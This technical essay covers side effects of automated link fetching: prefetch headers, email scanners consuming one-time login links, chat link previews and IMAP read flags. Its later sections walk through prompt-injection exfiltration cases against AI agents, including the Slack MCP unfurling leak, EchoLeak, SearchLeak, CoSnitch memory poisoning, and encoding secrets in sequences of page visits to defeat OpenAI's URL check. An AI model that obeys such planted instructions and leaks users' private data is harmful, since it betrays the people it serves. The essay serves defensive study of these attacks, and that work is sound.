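When a browser prefetches a page, it sends the header "Sec-Purpose: prefetch", adding "prerender" if it is prerendering. This header serves the same purpose as the accelerator's "X-moz" header. The table shows what this and the other safeguards can do.

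| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site opt-in through speculation rules | early loading of links on sites whose owners never asked for it | destructive links that the rules include by mistake |
| Excluding addresses such as /logout | early loading of those addresses under the rules | destructive addresses that nobody listed |
| Sec-Purpose header | effects that the server refuses or postpones when it sees the header | effects on servers that don't check for it |
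| No cross-site prefetch if the user has cookies for the destination | one site's rules using the user's login on another site | links within the same site |
| Delaying scripts until the user opens the page | visits and advertisement views that those scripts count | anything the server does on receiving the request |

Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) notes that a library or platform, rather than the person who wrote the links, may opt a site in to prefetching, and it mentions large rollouts by WordPress and the network company Cloudflare. If a wiki's platform allowed prefetching of all its links, a logged-in user's browser could delete the budget page much as the accelerator would have. The guide says that links that change something by GET are "sadly" not uncommon. Cloudflare's product reduces the danger by answering prefetch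 requests only from copies it already holds, so they never reach the site's own server.

Chrome also loads some pages before the user visits them, even if the site has set no speculation rules. Web Performance Calendar reports that Chrome prerenders certain pages when people use the address bar or the bookmark bar. According to Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations*, Chrome prerenders an address if its confidence that the user will visit it exceeds 50%.

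Servers also have to check for the right header, whose name has changed from "X-Moz" to "Purpose" to "Sec-Purpose" (http.dev). The "Sec-" prefix prevents scripts on a page from faking the value. Until 2025, Chrome sent only the "Purpose" header for one common type of prefetch link. In May, Chromestatus (2025) announced a plan in *Intent to Ship* to add "Sec-Purpose" to these requests, and in June it announced a plan to remove "Purpose". A server that checks only for "Purpose" would then stop recognizing Chrome's prefetches, just as sites stopped recognizing the accelerator's in October 2005.

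### AI crawlers and browsing agents

The incidents above involved search crawlers and a prefetcher, so they don't show how often AI systems trigger destructive links. But an AI agent exploring a site in a user's account follows links as a crawler does and, like the prefetcher, has the user's logged-in access.

Most of the browser safeguards would not apply to such an agent. Browsers send the Sec-Purpose header when they load a page speculatively, but they treat a page opened by an agent as an ordinary visit, even if the agent is only gathering information for a plan. A shop that postpones cart changes during prefetching would therefore change the cart immediately. Speculation rules apply only to the browser's own prefetcher and don't restrict what an agent opens.

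Sites can also list off-limits addresses in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers comply with it voluntarily. MDN suggests that developers check this file for addresses that are unsafe to prefetch, and an agent's developers could do so too. The file would probably omit some unsafe addresses, because site owners write it mainly to control what search engines collect.

Confirmation dialogs help only with agents that click links in a real browser, which runs the script that shows the dialog. Even then, the agent may answer yes. An agent that extracts the address and fetches it with a separate tool bypasses the script, as the accelerator did.

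Developers could have an agent send the Sec-Purpose header with the requests it makes while planning, since only scripts in web pages are barred from setting it. Servers that already postpone side effects for prefetching could then do the same for the agent. But some servers refuse prefetch requests altogether, so the agent would have to plan without those pages or request them again as ordinary visits.

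## Email security scanners that use one-time links before the recipient

Email security scanners open links that nobody has clicked, much as Google Web Accelerator did, but they do it to look for malware and fraudulent pages. This causes trouble with links that work only once. Many services let people log in without a password by emailing a "magic link", whose address contains a token, a long random string that the server accepts a single time. Suppose the wiki from the earlier example offers such links:

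1. The user asks to log in, and the wiki emails a link to /login?token=k7x.
2. A scanner at the user's company fetches the link to test the page.
3. The server finds the token valid, logs the visitor in and marks the token as used.
4. The user clicks the link and gets an error.

The wiki treats possession of the token as proof of identity, so it has no reason to turn the scanner away.

### What a scanner does with a link

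Security products combine several kinds of check, and some of them never contact the site:

- Rewriting replaces the address with one that leads through the security company's own server.
- A reputation lookup compares the address with a list of known malicious ones.
- Fetching requests the address from the site, with a GET or a HEAD.
- Detonation opens the page in an isolated browser, runs its scripts and watches for harmful behavior.

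Only fetching and detonation can use up a token. Safe Links, a feature of Microsoft Defender, combines all these approaches. Microsoft says it scans addresses before delivery, rewrites them by default, and checks them against a list when the user clicks. In the background, it also detonates addresses that lack a valid reputation.

Users often suspect link rewriting because they can see it. In *Magic links don’t work when Outlook “safe links” are enabled*, a forum thread about the publishing platform Ghost, the first poster asked whether rewriting had garbled the login code or a scan had used it up. Other users traced their failures to a scan. The University of Wisconsin–Madison rewrites links with a product from the security company Proofpoint, and according to its *Email Security* page, one-time links typically still work.

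A scan can also happen after the user clicks. The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links* describes scanners that intercept the click, open the address, and then redirect the user's browser to the same address, so the server receives two requests from one click.

### Failed logins

Auth0, which handles logins for other companies' websites, describes the problem in *Safelinks process*. The scanner's GET request uses up the one-time link, so the recipient gets an error when they click it. Auth0 changed its default handling for all customers in July 2022.

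Before that, customers had complained in the forum thread *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*. One blamed software from the security company Mimecast, while another noticed many requests from Microsoft's IP addresses. Some users requested several more links and had their accounts blocked as a result. A third customer found that corporate users who couldn't log in with their work addresses could log in with personal Gmail accounts.

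A log in another thread, *Magic link OTP invalidated*, suggests that a scanner can log in as the user as well as use up the link. Five seconds after a user requested a link, Auth0 recorded a successful login from a browser that wasn't the user's. The log doesn't show what opened the link, but the timing fits a scanner.

### How many clicks are automatic

*Bot clicks in 2026*, by the newsletter analytics company GlueLetter, classified 56% of about 105 million clicks between January and May 2026 as automatic. The share was 84.8% for addresses ending in ".gov" and 7.0% for gmail.com, which fits the pattern that Auth0's customers noticed. GlueLetter had reported 36.5% overall for January to October 2025. Omeda, which runs a marketing platform for publishers, puts the share at 87.3% for the first quarter of 2026, across 1.77 billion emails.

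These figures are rough. Both companies sell bot filtering, and both infer from patterns which clicks are automatic. Omeda, for example, discards any click within five seconds of sending, though it concedes that some people click that fast. The two also disagree about Outlook addresses. Omeda found more automatic clicks than human ones in late 2025, while GlueLetter found that 28.3% were automatic in early 2026.

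The share of clicks that are automatic also overstates the share of messages affected. If a scanner opens all 20 links in a newsletter and the reader opens one, 95% of the clicks are automatic even though a person read the message. Still, a service that emails one-time links to workplaces should expect scanners to open many of them.

### When the fetch approves, confirms or unsubscribes

A user will notice a failed login, but a scanner can do more harm by opening a link that makes a decision on the recipient's behalf.

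A company used an older Microsoft product to email staff links for approving or rejecting requests. Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links??*, reported that requests had started getting approved the moment the email arrived. "Approve" was the first link in the message and "Reject" the second. When Kwitny swapped them, the requests were rejected instead. Kwitny then logged IP addresses and concluded that Defender was responsible.

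Scanners can also undo a security measure. When Auth0 blocks an account after repeated failed logins, it emails the owner a link to unblock it. According to Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners*, a scanner can follow this link, and the owner then sees an error even though the account is already unblocked. This removes the block before the owner can consider who was guessing the password. As of February 2024, a GET still triggered the unblocking, and Auth0 offered no workaround. Maksym, in *Safelink process with Microsoft outlook*, solved the problem only by adding an exception to Safe Links.

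Scanners can also confirm email addresses. Services send confirmation links to check that the owner of an address agreed to sign up. If a stranger enters somebody else's work address, a scanner may confirm the sign-up without the owner opening the message. Word to the Wise's *Barracuda filters clicking all links* (2013) warned that filters from the security company Barracuda might affect such links and unsubscribe people without their knowledge. Abenity, which runs discount programs for members of other organizations, says that Safe Links unsubscribes all of a campaign's recipients as a side effect. In Spam Resource's *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* (2022), a specialist in email delivery doubts that scanners unsubscribe millions of people, but has often seen them remove a client's own executives from its mailing list.

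Barracuda says its scanner's clicks can create tickets in a customer service system or make it look as if an employee has failed a phishing test. When a marketing email links to a page that starts a login automatically, scanners can trigger so many logins that real users can't get in, according to Auth0's *Login Links in Emails and Safe Links Scanners Leading to Rate Limit*.

### Why one-click unsubscribing uses POST

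The IETF published a standard for unsubscribing, RFC 8058, because scanners could unsubscribe people by accident. Bulk emails can carry a List-Unsubscribe header, which mail programs use to show their own unsubscribe button. The standard, *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), explains that anti-spam software often fetches every link in the headers, and that a sender cannot automatically tell such a fetch from a person's request. Senders had therefore made the link open a page with a confirmation button.

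The confirmation page protects against scanners, but it also interferes with legitimate automation. A mail provider may want to unsubscribe a user who reports a message as junk, or a mailbox whose owner has abandoned it, and in both cases nobody is looking at the sender's page. Senders also want unsubscribing to be easy, because people who can't unsubscribe tend to report the mail as junk, and providers then deliver less of it to the inbox.

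The solution was to make GET and POST requests to the same address do different things. The sender adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, to show support for this.

| Request to /unsubscribe/k7x | Result |
|---|---|
| GET | a page with a confirmation button |
| POST with the text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click" | immediate removal from the list |

A scanner that only fetches the address no longer does any harm. The standard forbids mail providers from sending the POST without the user's consent, but does not specify how they should obtain it. It also forbids senders from answering the POST with a redirect, partly because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs.

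Levine and Herkula also had to guard against forgery. A spammer could copy another list's unsubscribe address into the headers of junk mail, so that people who reported the junk would lose their subscription to a list they wanted. They therefore recommend that each address contain a hard-to-forge component, and they require the sender to cover both headers with a DKIM signature, which ties the message to a domain. They also forbid cookies in the POST, so that the sender can't connect it with the user's earlier browsing.

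According to TechRadar, Google and Yahoo now expect bulk senders to follow RFC 8058. The standard doesn't cover links in the body of a message, and it relies on scanners not sending the POST request. Moosend, an email marketing company, says that its confirmation page blocks 98% of false unsubscribes, but that some aggressive security systems bypass the page by processing the header.

### Remedies for one-time links

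Login and confirmation links have no equivalent standard, so each service chooses its own defense. The table shows whether the recipient can still use the link or code after each type of scan, assuming the service has no other protection.

| Defense | Scanner sends only HEAD | Scanner sends GET | Scanner also runs scripts | Scanner also presses buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring HEAD requests | yes | no | no | no |
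| Page that submits a form by script | yes | yes | no | no |
| Page with a button | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Token tied to the requesting browser | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Typed code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Link valid for several uses | yes | yes | yes | yes, while uses remain |

Ignoring HEAD requests is the easiest change. NextAuth.js' *Allow Email Signups Behind Corporate Link Checker*, a page in the login library's documentation, says that Safe Links sends a HEAD request to each link and that the library's code treats this as a use of the token. A few lines of code prevent this by answering every HEAD request with a success code before any other code runs. But Auth0 attributes its failures to GET requests, which this change does not affect. Ghost released a fix for its own login links, but a user later reported that links still expired for a subscriber who apparently used software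 from Trend Micro, another security company.

A page with a button is more reliable, and Supabase, which provides databases and logins for apps, recommends it. It works like the confirmation form for the wiki's delete link and requires an extra click from the user. Some developers avoid that click by having a script submit the form as soon as the page loads, but a scanner that opens the page in a browser runs the script too.

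A service can tie a token to a browser by storing a cookie when the user requests the link and accepting the token only with that cookie. It has to reject a scanner without marking the token as used. This method fails for people who request a link on a laptop and open it on a phone, and it can't protect invitations, approvals or unsubscribe links, because the recipient never requested them. The cookie's settings also matter. Microsoft warns that sites relying on SameSite=Strict cookies may ask users to log in again when they open a link from its chat program Teams, because the link passes through a checking page on another site.

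Supabase also suggests sending a code for the user to type in. A scan can't use up the code by opening a link, but the user has to copy it and might enter it on a fraudulent site. Sectigo, which issues security certificates for websites, combines a link with a code. It validates the domain only after the recipient opens the link, pastes in the code from the email and submits the form.

One of Auth0's customers proposed links that work repeatedly for about ten minutes. These would still work after a scan, but anyone else who obtained the link in that time could also use it. Microsoft also recommends holding messages until scanning finishes, which could use up part of a short time limit. Allowing several uses doesn't help with an approval link, because the scanner's visit has already approved the request.

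### Detecting scanners, and why they hide

Some login companies try to recognize scanners instead. In Descope's *Checking for Email Scanners*, suspected scanners get a page with a button, while everyone else skips it. Stytch identifies scanners using signals from the visiting device and doesn't count their clicks as login attempts. Most users avoid the extra click, but an undetected scanner still uses up the link.

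Scanners have good reason to look like ordinary visitors, although it would be much simpler if they identified themselves, as browsers do with the Sec-Purpose header when they prefetch. An attacker who could recognize a scanner could show it a harmless page and save the fraudulent one for people. Microsoft says it scans links again when the user clicks because attackers already send links that are benign at first. In *Barracuda Email Block* (2021), a developer whose confirmation emails were affected by Barracuda's filter posted a log in which the client fetching the link identified itself as Internet Explorer 8, then a twelve-year-old browser. Barracuda says that exempting a few of its IP addresses once prevented unwanted clicks but no longer does.

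Detection therefore puts login companies and security companies at odds, even though both are trying to protect the same person. Any signal that helps Stytch recognize a scanner could also help a phisher, but if security companies remove the signal, the login links break again. A button or a typed code avoids this conflict because the login company doesn't need to identify the visitor.

Administrators can also exempt certain senders from scanning. Kwitny did this for the approval emails, but acknowledged that an outsider could forge the exempt address to bypass the checks. An exemption that also required a valid DKIM signature would be harder to abuse.

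### AI agents that open emailed links

An AI agent that opens links while exploring a mailbox can cause all of these effects. Documented cases in real mailboxes are hard to find, but *SIRAJ* (2025), which generates test attacks on agents, includes a simulated one. The user told the agent to look for account notices and complete any verification. The agent found a fake Microsoft security notice and opened its link, and only then reported that the domain didn't match Microsoft's and that clicking might expose the user to malware. It was following the user's instructions, but the address was in the message, so it could have checked the domain before clicking.

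The defenses that stop scanners add a step that only a person is expected to complete, so they would do less to stop an agent. An agent that controls a browser can press a confirmation button, and one that can read the mailbox can copy a code into Sectigo's form.

An agent can read the text around a link, which often reveals what the link does. It could treat links labeled "Approve", "Confirm" or "Unsubscribe" as writes and list them in its preview without opening them. If the user agrees to unsubscribe and the message supports RFC 8058, the agent can send the POST with the consent that the standard requires. The agent should open a login link only when the plan needs it, because opening it in a temporary browser during planning may use up the token before the user approves the plan.

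Holding back every emailed link would be safer still, but an agent asked to summarize a newsletter's articles has to open some of the links. Newsletter links often pass through a tracking service, so their addresses may not show where they lead. The agent then has to rely on the sender's link text, which may be misleading.

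## Link previews that leak data or trigger actions

Many messaging apps preview a link posted in a chat by showing the page's title and a picture beneath it, a process developers call unfurling. To make the preview, a program has to request the page before anyone clicks the link. Like an email scanner's fetch, this request can trigger actions at the address. It also gives the server information, which can include the user's private data if an AI agent wrote the message.

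### Who makes the request

Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) compared popular chat apps on iPhones and Android phones. The apps used three preview designs, which differ in who requests the linked page.

| Who requests the page | What the page's server learns | Apps in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's device | the full address, the time and the sender's IP address | iMessage, Signal, Viber, WhatsApp |
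| The recipient's device | the full address, the time and the recipient's IP address | two apps that Mysk did not name |
| The app company's server | the full address, the time and the company's IP address | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom |

Threema, TikTok and WeChat made no link previews, and Signal let users turn them off.

An IP address reveals a person's approximate location. The risk is modest if the sender's device makes the request, because the sender chose the link and presumably trusts it. In the two unnamed apps, however, a stranger could learn the approximate location of a recipient, who had not chosen the link, by sending a link to the stranger's own server. The recipient only had to see the message. Mysk reported the problem to both companies, and one was still working on its fix when the study came out.

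When a company server fetches the link, it hides the sender and recipient from the site, but the company receives a copy of whatever the link leads to, which could be a contract or a medical record that the sender meant for one person. Most of the servers in the study downloaded up to a fixed limit of between 15 and 50 megabytes, which is enough for most documents. Slack told Mysk that it kept link previews for about 30 minutes.

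LINE's link previews combined the drawbacks of several designs. Its chats were end-to-end encrypted, so only the participants' devices should have been able to read them. But the app sent links from those chats to a LINE server, which passed both users' IP addresses to the linked site. LINE stopped forwarding the IP addresses but continued to send the links to its server.

Some of these designs may have changed since 2020. By February 2021, Facebook had turned off link previews in Messenger and Instagram chats for European users because the previews did not comply with European rules. Willison (2024) still listed Slack and Discord among the apps that fetch posted links in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. A public test in 2026 recorded requests from the preview bots of Slack and Telegram.

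### Effects at the address

Mysk also documented how link previews affected the server hosting the linked file. The researchers put a 2.6-gigabyte file on their own server and sent a link to it in an Instagram message. Several Facebook servers started downloading the file at once and downloaded about 24.7 gigabytes in total. Facebook replied that this was working as intended.

Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran the scripts on linked pages for at least 20 seconds. The test script only sent a request back to the researchers' server, but a script that submits a confirmation form would presumably have run too, as it does in some email scanners.

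Unlike Google Web Accelerator, a company's preview server is not logged in to the linked site, so it can trigger only actions that need no login, such as those behind an open wiki's delete links or one-time approval links. Mysk did not test such links.

### How an AI agent turns a link preview into a leak

In all three designs the page's server receives the full address. This matters little when a person has copied the address from a browser. But an agent can compose a new address, and prompt injection allows an outsider to influence what the agent puts in it. Suppose an agent can read a company's private Slack channels and post to one of them:

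1. A user asks the agent to summarize a document and post the summary to the team's channel.
2. The document contains an instruction planted by an attacker.
3. The agent follows the instruction and adds a link to its message. The link leads to the attacker's server, and part of its address is text from another private channel.
4. Slack's server requests the address to make a link preview.
5. The attacker finds the private text in the server's log of requested addresses.

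A link preview can leak data without anyone clicking the link. A tracking pixel in an email works similarly, but its sender fixes the address in advance, while here the agent puts data the attacker has never seen into the address.

The user's approval gives little protection. The plan contains one write, and the agent labels it correctly:

P = {summary posted to the team's channel}

A = {summary posted to the team's channel, private text sent to the attacker}

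The effect that P omits comes from a read that another company's software performs after the user has approved the plan. An agent could therefore classify all its own calls correctly and still present an incomplete preview. A user who checks the whole message might notice a strange address, but attackers can also hide data in a link with invisible characters.

### From a warning to a catalogued flaw

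Security researcher Johann Rehberger described this leak in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. According to Slack's documentation at the time, Slack unfurled all links by default, including those posted by apps. Rehberger posted a link through a small program and showed the resulting entry in a web server's log, which named Slack's fetcher. The program could prevent the request by setting "unfurl_links" and "unfurl_media" to false in each message.

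A year later Rehberger found the same weakness in a tool that many people had installed. When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, it published several example servers, including one that lets agents read and post in Slack. This server did not set the two options. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two demonstrations:

- Claude Code analyzed a source file containing invisible instructions, took a secret key from another file on the developer's computer, and posted a link containing the key.
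- Claude Desktop summarized a document for a team and posted a link containing the latest message from a different channel.

In both cases Slack sent the data to Rehberger's server. Most AI applications ask the user before they call a tool, but Rehberger expects many users to turn off this confirmation over time. Doing so is risky even if an administrator has restricted the Slack server to posting in a single private channel, because unfurling a link in a message that only the team can read still sends a request to an outside server.

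Rehberger reported the flaw on May 27, 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, but Rehberger could not tell whether the two were connected. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-34072 in the international catalog of security vulnerabilities that July. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger had scored it 7.5. The flaw's severity depends largely on what else the agent can read.

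Anthropic no longer maintains the server, and Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) lists no fixed version. Users can fix their copies by adding the two options. The package had more than 14,000 downloads a week when Rehberger wrote, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of people exposed because one user may download a package many times.

In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor tested the problem more widely. Its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* invited people to try their own combinations of agent and messaging app against a website that recorded link preview requests and the data they carried. OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps, leaked data by default when used with Telegram. Participants chose what to test and report, so the results identify vulnerable combinations but don't show how common they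 are.

### How often an agent obeys

These demonstrations don't show how often an agent would follow the planted instruction. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Silent Egress* for a related setup, where the instruction arrives in the page fetched for a link preview. Their software automatically fetched any page the user mentioned and gave its title, description and text to a small open model, qwen2.5:7b. The user asked only for a summary, but the page contained an instruction to use a web request tool to send a secret from the model's input to an outside server.

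In 238 of 240 runs, the model followed the instruction to send the whole secret in one request. When instructed to send four separate fragments, it contacted the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user's summary contained no sign of the leak.

Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by placing the secret directly in the model's input and giving the model almost no other guidance. They suspect that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only this one. The percentages probably don't apply to current agents, which run on far stronger models, some of them trained to resist injected instructions. Attackers can still use the same route, since a page's description can reach the model even if the user never sees it.

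### Microsoft Copilot and trusted relays

An agent's answer can leak data without a messaging app if the program that displays the answer loads images automatically. Rehberger reported this kind of leak in ChatGPT in early 2023, and also in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft fixed the leak in Bing Chat that May with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load content. Three later attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants show how much such a list can fail to block.

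*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyzes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs found in January 2025. Copilot answers questions using an employee's work email and files. An attacker sent the employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Its answer included an image whose address contained some of that material, and the employee's software tried to load the image immediately.

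The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's domain. But it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages for link previews, and this service accepted any address. The image's address therefore pointed to the Teams service, which then requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. Whether it was the first is doubtful, given Rehberger's report two years earlier. It was "real-world" only in the sense that the product was real, since Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

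Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on the search page of the same product. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot searched the victim's mail and began to write an answer containing an image. A filter was supposed to turn any such image into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. The trusted relay this time was Bing, whose image search accepts the address of a picture and uses Microsoft's own servers to fetch it. In the demonstration the stolen data was the title of an email, which is often enough to reveal a login code.

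In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link made Copilot Personal, the consumer version, run an attacker's instructions as soon as the page opened. Copilot looked up data in the victim's connected accounts, put it into a URL, and requested that URL with its own function for summarizing web pages, so the attack needed neither an image nor a relay. A content security policy would not have applied to this request, because it covers what a page loads in the browser.

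Varonis also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a page, hidden text in the page could lead Copilot to save an attacker's instruction in its permanent memory. The summary looked normal, but the instruction applied to the user's later conversations until the user found and deleted it.

| Case | What sent the data out | What the user did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack MCP server, 2025 | Slack's link preview | gave an agent a task involving a planted instruction | none from Anthropic; users can edit the code |
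| EchoLeak, 2025 | an image load, relayed by Teams | asked Copilot a question | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| OpenClaw on Telegram, 2026 | Telegram's link preview | used the default settings | users can turn link previews off |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | an image load, relayed by Bing | clicked a link | Microsoft had fixed it by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, 2026 | Copilot's own page fetch | clicked a link | Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026, eight months after the report |

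All five are demonstrations by researchers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reported no known attacks that used SearchLeak, and Varonis had seen none that used CoSnitch. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak is hard to notice. Varonis points out that the request carrying the data looks the same on the network as Copilot's request for any other page.

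### Turning link previews off

The simplest defense is to stop the app from fetching links in an agent's messages. Slack allows this for each message, and OpenClaw has a setting for its Telegram channel. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer the choice for individual chats too, so people could keep link previews in their ordinary conversations. Little is lost by turning previews off, since the links still work.

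Even with link previews turned off, the user can still click the link and send the data that way. The defense also depends on every developer whose program posts messages to set the options that disable previews, and the Slack MCP server shows how easily a developer can leave them out. Developers must set these options in the program's fixed code, because if the agent could choose them for each message, an injected instruction could turn previews back on. The options also don't cover images in the agent's own interface or pages the agent fetches itself.

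### Allow-lists, redirects and relays

An allow-list restricts automatic requests to approved domains. Lan and colleagues compared it with other defenses in a smaller set of runs, 30 for each defense. A stern warning in the model's standing instructions reduced successful leaks from 100% to 67%. Tags marking the web page as untrusted made no difference by themselves, but combining them with the warning reduced leaks to 57%. With the allow-list, the model still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the list blocked every attempt.

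This is good evidence for enforcing the rule outside the model, but no sensible allowlist would contain the attacker's domain. Real attackers look for a route through an allowed domain, and there are two kinds of route.

A trusted site can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reported a way around ChatGPT's check on links and images. According to SecurityWeek, the check always treated bing.com as safe, and Bing's search results use tracking links that forward the visitor to another site. A program can guard against this by checking each address in the redirect chain before following it.

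With a relay, the trusted server makes the second request, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot. The client makes only one request, to an approved domain, and has no further address to check. Only the list's owner can close this gap, by finding every service on the approved domains that fetches addresses supplied by others. Varonis recommends such a review. The review is a large job for a company with as many services as Microsoft, and a new feature can reopen the gap.

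Lan and colleagues also tested a defense they call redirect detection, which stopped every leak. It blocked numeric IP addresses, certain domain endings, and addresses containing words such as "steal" or "collect", but it did not follow redirects. An attacker who knew the list could choose other words.

### OpenAI's rule for automatic fetches

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026) describes a safeguard that checks a link's exact address rather than whether the site is trustworthy. An OpenAI crawler records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has already recorded it. If so, the fetch goes ahead. Otherwise, the system directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

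The reasoning is that an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain data from it. An address the agent has just composed from a private message will almost certainly be missing from the index, whatever its domain. The rule also permits far more of the web than a list of approved sites could. OpenAI worries that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

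An agent that visits only public addresses can still leak information through which ones it visits. An attacker who owns a website with 36 indexed pages can assign one to each letter and digit, then have the agent visit them in the order that spells the secret. Radware's *ZombieAgent* used fixed addresses this way to get around an earlier rule that barred ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had been given. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that the trick still works under the new rule and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it.

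Each fetch can reveal up to log₂ N bits if there are N addresses to choose from. For 36 addresses that is about 5.2 bits, or one character, so a six-digit login code takes six fetches. With 1,000 indexed pages, each standing for three digits, the same code takes two fetches.

Rehberger suggests either preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session or storing the first response for a few minutes. This would help a good deal against the simple scheme with one page per digit, because about 85% of six-digit codes repeat a digit. It would hardly matter against the scheme with 1,000 pages, since the two halves of a code are identical only once in 1,000 cases. Either measure makes large leaks slow and easy to notice, but a short secret can still get out.

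The address check also has to be in place everywhere. ChatGPT's first version dates from December 2023, and Rehberger later found that the iPhone and Mac apps did not use it. The check also can't control other companies' software. If an agent posts a link in Slack, Slack's own settings determine whether its server fetches the link, and OpenAI's index plays no part.

OpenAI promises only that the address will not quietly reveal the user's data, so fetching it could still change something on the receiving site. For example, an open wiki's delete link may be public, and a crawler may well have recorded it. The rule would then let an agent fetch that link without asking.

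## Reads that other people can see

Other people can sometimes see that a read happened, even when it leaves all the data intact. An email's sender may learn when the recipient opened it, and a document's owner may see which colleagues have looked at it. These cases reveal that someone read the item, whereas link previews can leak private data by sending it out in a URL.

### How IMAP marks mail as seen

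Many mail programs use a protocol called IMAP to read a mailbox that stays on a server. The server stores flags for each message, including one called \Seen, and mail programs show messages without that flag as unread. A mail program can set the flag with the STORE command, which is meant for altering data. The FETCH command is meant for retrieving data, but it can set the flag too. The current IMAP standard gives FETCH two ways to request a message's text, BODY[] and BODY.PEEK[]. Both return the same text, but only BODY[] sets the flag.

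The flag depends on the form of the request, not on how much the client reads. The brackets can name a part of the message, and requesting only that part still sets the flag. One example in the standard uses BODY[] to request only the dates and senders of three messages, which marks all three as seen. An agent that listed a mailbox this way would mark every message as read after fetching only its date and sender. It could get the same details from the ENVELOPE item, which doesn't change the flag.

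Suppose the owner of a mailbox has 12 unread messages and asks an agent to summarize the unread mail.

| | With BODY[] | With BODY.PEEK[] |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | the same | the same |
| Unread messages afterward | 0 | 12 |
| What the owner finds | nothing marks the 12 messages as new | the mailbox as it was |
| A second run an hour later | skips the 12 messages | summarizes them again |

If the summary leaves out an invoice, the owner may never notice it, because it is no longer marked as unread. The seen flag also doesn't record who read the message, so in a shared mailbox where everyone has the same flags, colleagues may assume that somebody is already dealing with a customer's complaint. The mail server mox, according to a comment in its code, marks fetched messages as seen and then broadcasts the changes to every connected client.

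The agent could clear the flags afterward, but only if it had noted which messages were unread. Even then, it might clear the flag on a message the owner had read in the meantime.

Programmers can set the flag without knowing it, because they usually call a library that chooses the command for them. Thomas, in *Does ImapClient.GetMessage change the seen attribute?*, found that loading messages through one such library marked them as read in a Gmail inbox, and the library's developers added a "peek" version in response. Schmitz (2021), in *IMAP and BODY.PEEK*, pointed out that the widely used download tool curl also fetched mail with BODY[]. According to Microsoft, Outlook doesn't fetch with BODY[], so it can leave the flag unchanged until a person opens the message. A client can also open the mailbox with EXAMINE instead of SELECT, which makes the mailbox read-only for that session.

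BODY.PEEK[] leaves the agent with no record of which messages it has already handled. ni-c's *imap-mcp* describes an MCP mail server that reads everything with BODY.PEEK[] and tags the messages it has passed to the agent with the keyword "AiSeen". The owner's unread marks stay as they were, and the keyword shows which marks are the agent's. But this means that the tool that lists new messages also writes to the mailbox, even though it remains available in the server's read-only mode. The developer evidently saw this problem, because the tool has a dry-run option. Glama's *imap-mcp* lists another server, which its developers call read-only "with one deliberate exception": agents can set keywords of this kind.

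### Gmail, Outlook and read receipts

Gmail's own programming interface treats fetching a message and marking it as read as separate operations. Unread mail has a label called UNREAD, which a program must send a request to remove. According to OpenWork Labs' *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*, that request needs a permission called gmail.modify. Microsoft's interface, Graph, stores read status in a property called isRead. According to Microsoft's *Update message*, a program changes a message's properties with a PATCH request, which requires permission to write to the mailbox.

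With the Gmail API, an owner can let an agent fetch mail without letting it mark mail as read. An ordinary IMAP login normally allows both. The same Gmail message may stay unread if an agent fetches it through the API and become read if the agent uses IMAP, so a preview based only on "read this email" can't show whether the message will be marked as read.

Separate requests can still have unexpected effects. Castro (2026), in *Microsoft Graph (Outlook mail): createReply flips source isRead to true*, reported that drafting a reply to an unread message marks the message as read if a program has changed it within about the last ten minutes. An agent that tags an unread message as urgent and then drafts a reply for the owner to review would trigger this, although neither request includes the read state. This is one user's report, but it includes exact steps for reproducing the effect. A forum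 moderator found no documentation of it and suspected that the server treats the reply as evidence that a person has dealt with the message. Castro works around the problem by marking the message as unread again after every draft.

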